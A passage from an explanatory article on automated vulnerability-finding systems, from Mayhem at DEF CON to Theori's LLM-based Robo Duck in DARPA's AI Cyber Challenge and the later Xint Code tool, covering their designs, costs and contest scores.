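Mayhem also had trouble with the game's infrastructure. DARPA had been so worried about leaks that the DEF CON organisers had to build their own version of its system, and they had little chance to test it with Mayhem. Their version swapped sender and receiver in the recorded network traffic, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem looked like an attack by Mayhem on PPP. Nighswander said his team read the records the other way round, but Mayhem could not detect the mistake. Rebert spent much of a night fixing it, which the looser DEF CON rules allowed, and Mayhem then found a few more crashes.

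The last-place finish is a poor measure of what the machine could do alone, because setup problems hurt its result and human help improved it. Williamson said he still didn't know how it would have done on equal terms. But the failure shows how narrow these systems were. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, contrasts them with current AI agents, which use many of the same analysis tools but can also read documentation and revise a plan when the output is unexpected.

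Mayhem beat the experts on at least one bug. The flaw let an attacker write one zero byte just past the end of a memory buffer. PPP's players could crash the program with it but thought turning it into an exploit would be very annoying. A teammate remembered that George Hotz was still working on what was probably the same bug when Mayhem used it against the team.

Nighswander learned afterwards how the exploit worked. The zero replaced the lowest byte of a stored address, which would change 256,052 to 256,000, for example. The program then restored its variables from the wrong place, and the scrambled values made it vulnerable to a second kind of attack. Brumley attributes the success to precision, since a machine can track far more detail about a program's state than a person can. He thinks people are better at judging where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack.

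PPP also copied Mayhem's patches when they looked good, and the network traffic showed other teams doing the same. Patches were public at DEF CON that year too, so copying one could save time, but a human team might have hidden a back door in its patch to catch anyone who copied it. Nighswander knew that Mayhem didn't do this. ForAllSecure had decided against back doors in the CGC because it feared that they would go wrong.

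## Theori and the AI system Robo Duck

PPP's founders, Brian Pak and Andrew Wesie, started Theori in 2016. The company is based in Austin, Texas. Pak is chief executive and Wesie is chief technology officer. It isn't clear when Nighswander moved to Theori from ForAllSecure. His RSA Conference profile lists him as a senior researcher.

His best-documented work at Theori is on Robo Duck, the cyber reasoning system (CRS) that the company entered in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) and named after its hacking team, The Duck. The AIxCC (2025) stage schedule lists him as the only speaker for the talk on Robo Duck's architecture at DEF CON that August.

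### The 2024 semi-final

AIxCC ran from 2023 to 2025. Like the Cyber Grand Challenge, it was a contest between CRSs, but these systems could call commercial language models. They worked on real open-source projects in C and Java, into which the organisers had inserted new bugs. Source code is easier to analyse than compiled programs, but these projects were very large, some reaching a gigabyte of source. An input might also have to pass through a file system or a network layer to reach a bug.

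Theori skipped the funded track of AIxCC because it lacked the information to write a proposal it believed in, according to its *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024). The company applied to the open track just before entries closed at the end of April 2024, and spared two employees, whom it doesn't name, for the project. Their system had four hours for each target, three mid-sized computers and $100 in model credits.

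That budget ruled out giving a model all the code. Theori calculated that reading the Linux kernel once would cost about $130 with the cheapest model available, at $0.25 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That implies about 520 million tokens, and even the models with the largest capacity could take in only 2 million at a time. Showing a model one code change at a time doesn't solve the problem either, because removing a length check may be harmless in one program and disastrous in another.

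Robo Duck came first, which earned Theori $2 million and one of seven places in the final. Theori said in a press release that over 100 teams competed, but in *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 42. Their study of the contest draws on the finalists' code and the organisers' score database. Taesoo Kim, who led the team that won the contest, is a co-author, and no co-author is listed as working for Theori, so any bias is more likely to affect the study's explanations than its scores.

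### Two accounts of the design

The company's 2024 post describes language models as aids to older methods. They could write test cases, clear obstacles for a fuzzer or sort the bugs it found. A year later, Theori (2025), in *AI Cyber Challenge and Theori's RoboDuck*, wrote that the team had chosen an "LLM-first" approach "from the outset", with fuzzing and static analysis as backup. (LLM stands for large language model.)

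These accounts are hard to reconcile. "The outset" may mean the start of work on the final, although the 2025 post says that much of the patching code dated from mid-2024. Both posts are unsigned, so neither shows what Nighswander thought at the time. The reasons given in 2025 for the approach were that it was the most interesting one, that AI agents already looked promising for security in 2023, and that the system would improve automatically whenever the models did.

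An agent here is a language model running in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a code search, receives the result and chooses the next call, until it produces an answer or reaches a limit. Robo Duck used agents for most of its work, but they cost too much to run over an entire codebase, so its first pass used a cheaper and much less accurate method.

### Narrowing down the suspects

Robo Duck began with static analysis, which looks for bugs by examining code without running it. Some of the bug reports came from Infer, a conventional analyser that traces the values a variable could take and generally reports any operation it can't prove safe. Theori fixed some bugs in Infer and used it only for C. By the team's criteria, about 99.9% of Infer's reports were false.

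Language models provided a second set of reports. Two different models each read the code first one function at a time, then in large chunks of several related files, which could reveal bugs that depended on how functions interact. To check a single code change, two agents examined it in parallel, one of them with the apparently irrelevant parts removed. A fuzzer ran at the same time, and another agent wrote inputs to help it reach code it had never reached.

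The result could be tens of thousands of reports, nearly all of them wrong. Robo Duck filtered them in two stages:

1. **Scoring.** A model reads a report and answers with one token, "likely" or "unlikely". The system ignores the answer itself and uses the probability the model assigned to each word, averaged over several tries. Two reports might both come out as "likely", one at 95% and the other at 55%, and the system can then rank them. Each score costs about $0.001.
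2. **Review.** An agent with tools for browsing the code checks whether the report is valid and adds details about how to trigger the bug. This costs about $0.50, so only the top 20% of reports get it, or fewer if the task reaches its spending cap.

Scoring 10,000 reports costs $10 and reviewing the highest-scoring 2,000 costs $1,000, compared with $5,000 to review them all. If one report in a thousand is real, as with Infer, the 10,000 reports contain ten real bugs. Filtering then costs $101 per real bug if all ten score in the top 20%. A scorer no better than chance would keep only two of them, at $505 each, slightly more than the $500 per bug for reviewing everything. The saving therefore depends on how well the score ranks real bugs, and Theori's post gives no figure for how many fall into the discarded 80%.

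The filter worked well on one example from a practice round, a backdoor that the organisers had hidden in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, and buried in nonsense comments. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) reports that the scorer gave the backdoor 100%, at a cost of $0.004. The reviewing agent then spent about $0.80 working out which bytes an input needed to reach it. Both prices were above the rough averages. At those prices, the filter would cost $1,640 for 10,000 reports instead of $1,010.

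### Triggering a bug and repairing it

Agents then tried to write a proof of vulnerability (POV) for each report that survived. Each project came with one or more harnesses, small programs that feed an input to the code under test. Robo Duck first wrote an "input encoder" for the harness, a Python function that turns meaningful values, such as a username and a password, into the exact bytes the harness expects. It tested the encoder separately and reused it for every bug reached through the same harness.

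Three agents then tried to produce the POV in parallel, each with a different model (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3). When one agent's input caused a crash, the system stopped the other two. This cost more but saved time, which mattered because submissions lost half their value by the deadline.

A second FreeRDP bug was harder than the backdoor. It was a real bug, which the project's developers fixed after the organisers had copied the code and after the model's training data ended. Infer's report gave little more than a line number and the words "Integer Overflow". The agent's first inputs failed before reaching that line. A debugging agent traced the failure to a missing protocol identifier near the start of the message and explained where to put it. The input worked after 40 minutes, at a cost of about $4.25.

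Theori's fuzzer had never found this bug in many hours on many processors, so the case is good evidence that a model's knowledge of a protocol can replace a lot of random search. It's weaker evidence of reliability, because Robo Duck had identified the bug in several test runs but rarely triggered it.

Patching started at the same time as work on the POV. An agent wrote the change as a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add. Separate code then tried to place the change correctly, since models often get the line numbers wrong. This failed repeatedly on the web server Nginx because similar code appeared in several places, and the agent eventually split the repair into four patches.

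When a POV arrived, Robo Duck ran it against the patch. If the program still crashed, Robo Duck started patching again with the POV as a test. This happened with a bug in the database engine SQLite, where a POV containing some 64,000 letter A's wrote past the end of a memory buffer. The system's existing patch turned out to be incomplete, so it used the POV to produce another. The organisers had not planted this bug. SQLite's developers fixed it and a related one on 5 August 2025.

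Finds like these impressed Nighswander most. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, he said the team had expected to solve the planted problems but was surprised to also find "real security bugs that are relevant today" that the software's developers didn't know about. Nighswander, who had won the Cyber Grand Challenge, called AIxCC "a massive shift in what I think is possible for the future".

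### Third place

The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. Robo Duck finished third and won $1.5 million. Theori (2025) said in its press release that Robo Duck found 34 vulnerabilities, but did not say how many it patched. A patch earned at most six points and Robo Duck got 101.6 points for patches, so at least 17 patches must have earned points.

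The two teams that placed above Theori gave language models a smaller role. Trail of Bits, a security company, broke the work into fixed steps and used models only where conventional tools fell short. Team Atlanta, led from Georgia Tech, combined many independent methods, including fuzzing, symbolic execution and eight patching agents. Team Atlanta's members were initially sceptical of AI tools, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

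| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for POVs | 79.6 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
| – of which Java | 27.0 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| Points for patches | 171.0 | 100.9 | 101.6 |
| Share of patches correct | 83.8% | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Penalty for inaccuracy | −0.4 | −0.6 | −16.3 |
| Last phase with activity (of 7) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |

It would be easy to read this as a defeat for the LLM-first approach, but the details point elsewhere. Without penalties, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227 to 220. The contest reduced a team's score on each challenge according to the share $r$ of its submissions that were accurate, and the reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit the formula

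$$\text{multiplier} = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

At 50% accuracy a team loses only 6% of its points for the challenge, but at 10% it loses about two-thirds. Robo Duck's bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, which is the pattern this scoring penalizes most. A likely cause, according to the study, is that it generated patches in parallel without checking properly for duplicates. Theori also allowed patches for bugs that Robo Duck had not managed to trigger, but only after a wait of at least 45 minutes and only if its earlier patches had done well. Unlike Robo Duck, both teams ranked above it calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover their known POVs.

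Lost time probably hurt Robo Duck more. It showed no activity after the fourth of seven phases, while Atlanta kept scoring to the end. Many of the later bugs were easy. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing could trigger 34 of the 63 planted bugs they studied, and they estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

Theori had seen the danger by 2024, when it wrote in a post that robustness was perhaps the most important quality in a system that nobody can restart. In CTF Radiooo's *01B* (2025), released a few weeks before the results, Nighswander and his colleague Tim discussed how brittle Robo Duck might be and why testing mattered. Theori wrote in its 2025 post that most of the failures the team had to fix were in the supporting code, such as scheduling and builds, rather than in the basic approach.

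The Java results are the best evidence for that approach. The organisers released all but one of the Java bugs in the first two phases, when most systems were still running, and Robo Duck got the highest POV score of any team. Fuzzing alone found only 4 of the 23 Java bugs, against 30 of 40 in C, so reading the code helped with these bugs. Robo Duck led Atlanta, but the comparison is not entirely fair because a fault kept Atlanta's system from working on any challenge from Apache POI, a Java library that held seven of the 23 bugs.

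Theori overstated how unusual its method was. It claimed in its 2025 post that no other team chose to have language models write POVs directly, but Zhang and colleagues found agents for this in five of the seven systems, including both that finished above Robo Duck. Theori differed in how much of the work it gave them. Before the winners were known, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) listed the finalists' main disagreements as whether AI should replace or supplement older tools, how to spend the model budget and how aggressively to submit. Theori probably missed second place because of how aggressively it submitted.

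### False alarms and Xint Code

Software maintainers complain that AI tools send them too many plausible but worthless reports. Robo Duck checked for false reports by running the POV, an input meant to trigger the bug, to see whether it crashed the program. This spared maintainers from checking false reports, but the system could still spend money on them. Test runs on projects such as Apache Tika, a tool that extracts text from files, cost hundreds of dollars each, partly because the system tried to trigger bugs that didn't exist.

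Most of the unplanned crashes Robo Duck found in SQLite had no security importance, so a crash alone doesn't prove that a bug is a vulnerability. Patches are even harder to check, because a change can stop the crash without fixing the underlying fault, or break something that no test covers. Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler patching agents and found by manual review that 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong.

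Theori's researchers later developed Xint Code, a commercial tool that scans source code. In *Xint's False Positive Rate*, Leano (2026) credits the same researchers with the AIxCC result but does not name them, so Nighswander's role in the product is unknown. Leano reports a false-positive rate below 25% for Xint Code, compared with more than 80% for some traditional tools.

In a scan of 600,000 lines of OpenSSL, the encryption library, Xint Code flagged 411 possible bugs in under six hours. It rated 17 as critical, and a researcher confirmed 14 of those by triggering the bug, a false-positive rate of 18%. Nobody checked the other 394 for this calculation, and Leano concedes that their rate may differ, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of everything Xint Code reports is real. Leano estimates 15 to 20 minutes per check, which means four to six hours for the 17 and more than 100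 hours for the full list. Checking only the critical reports is therefore sensible for a small security team.

### How far the field has moved

By September 2026, the company no longer treated finding bugs as the hard part. Leano (2026) argues in *Finding Bugs Isn't Enough* that AI has made discovery nearly a commodity, and that the need now is to confirm and fix what is found. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a platform for confirming and fixing bugs, but the price of discovery has fallen quickly.

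Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven generally available models on one critical flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The flaw was not in their training data. The best model from eight months earlier had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and by September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. One bug isn't enough to establish a general rate, but $4.24 is about what it cost Robo Duck in 2025 to trigger a single bug that Infer had already located.

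Using models well on a large codebase still takes engineering. In *How Xint Code Reads a Large Codebase*, Martin (2026) writes that a model left in a loop with tools tends to keep going over the same code and ideas, and that Xint Code's architecture is meant to prevent this. DARPA has remained a customer. In September 2026, Xint (2026) announced that the agency had selected it to look for vulnerabilities in messaging applications used in military communications.
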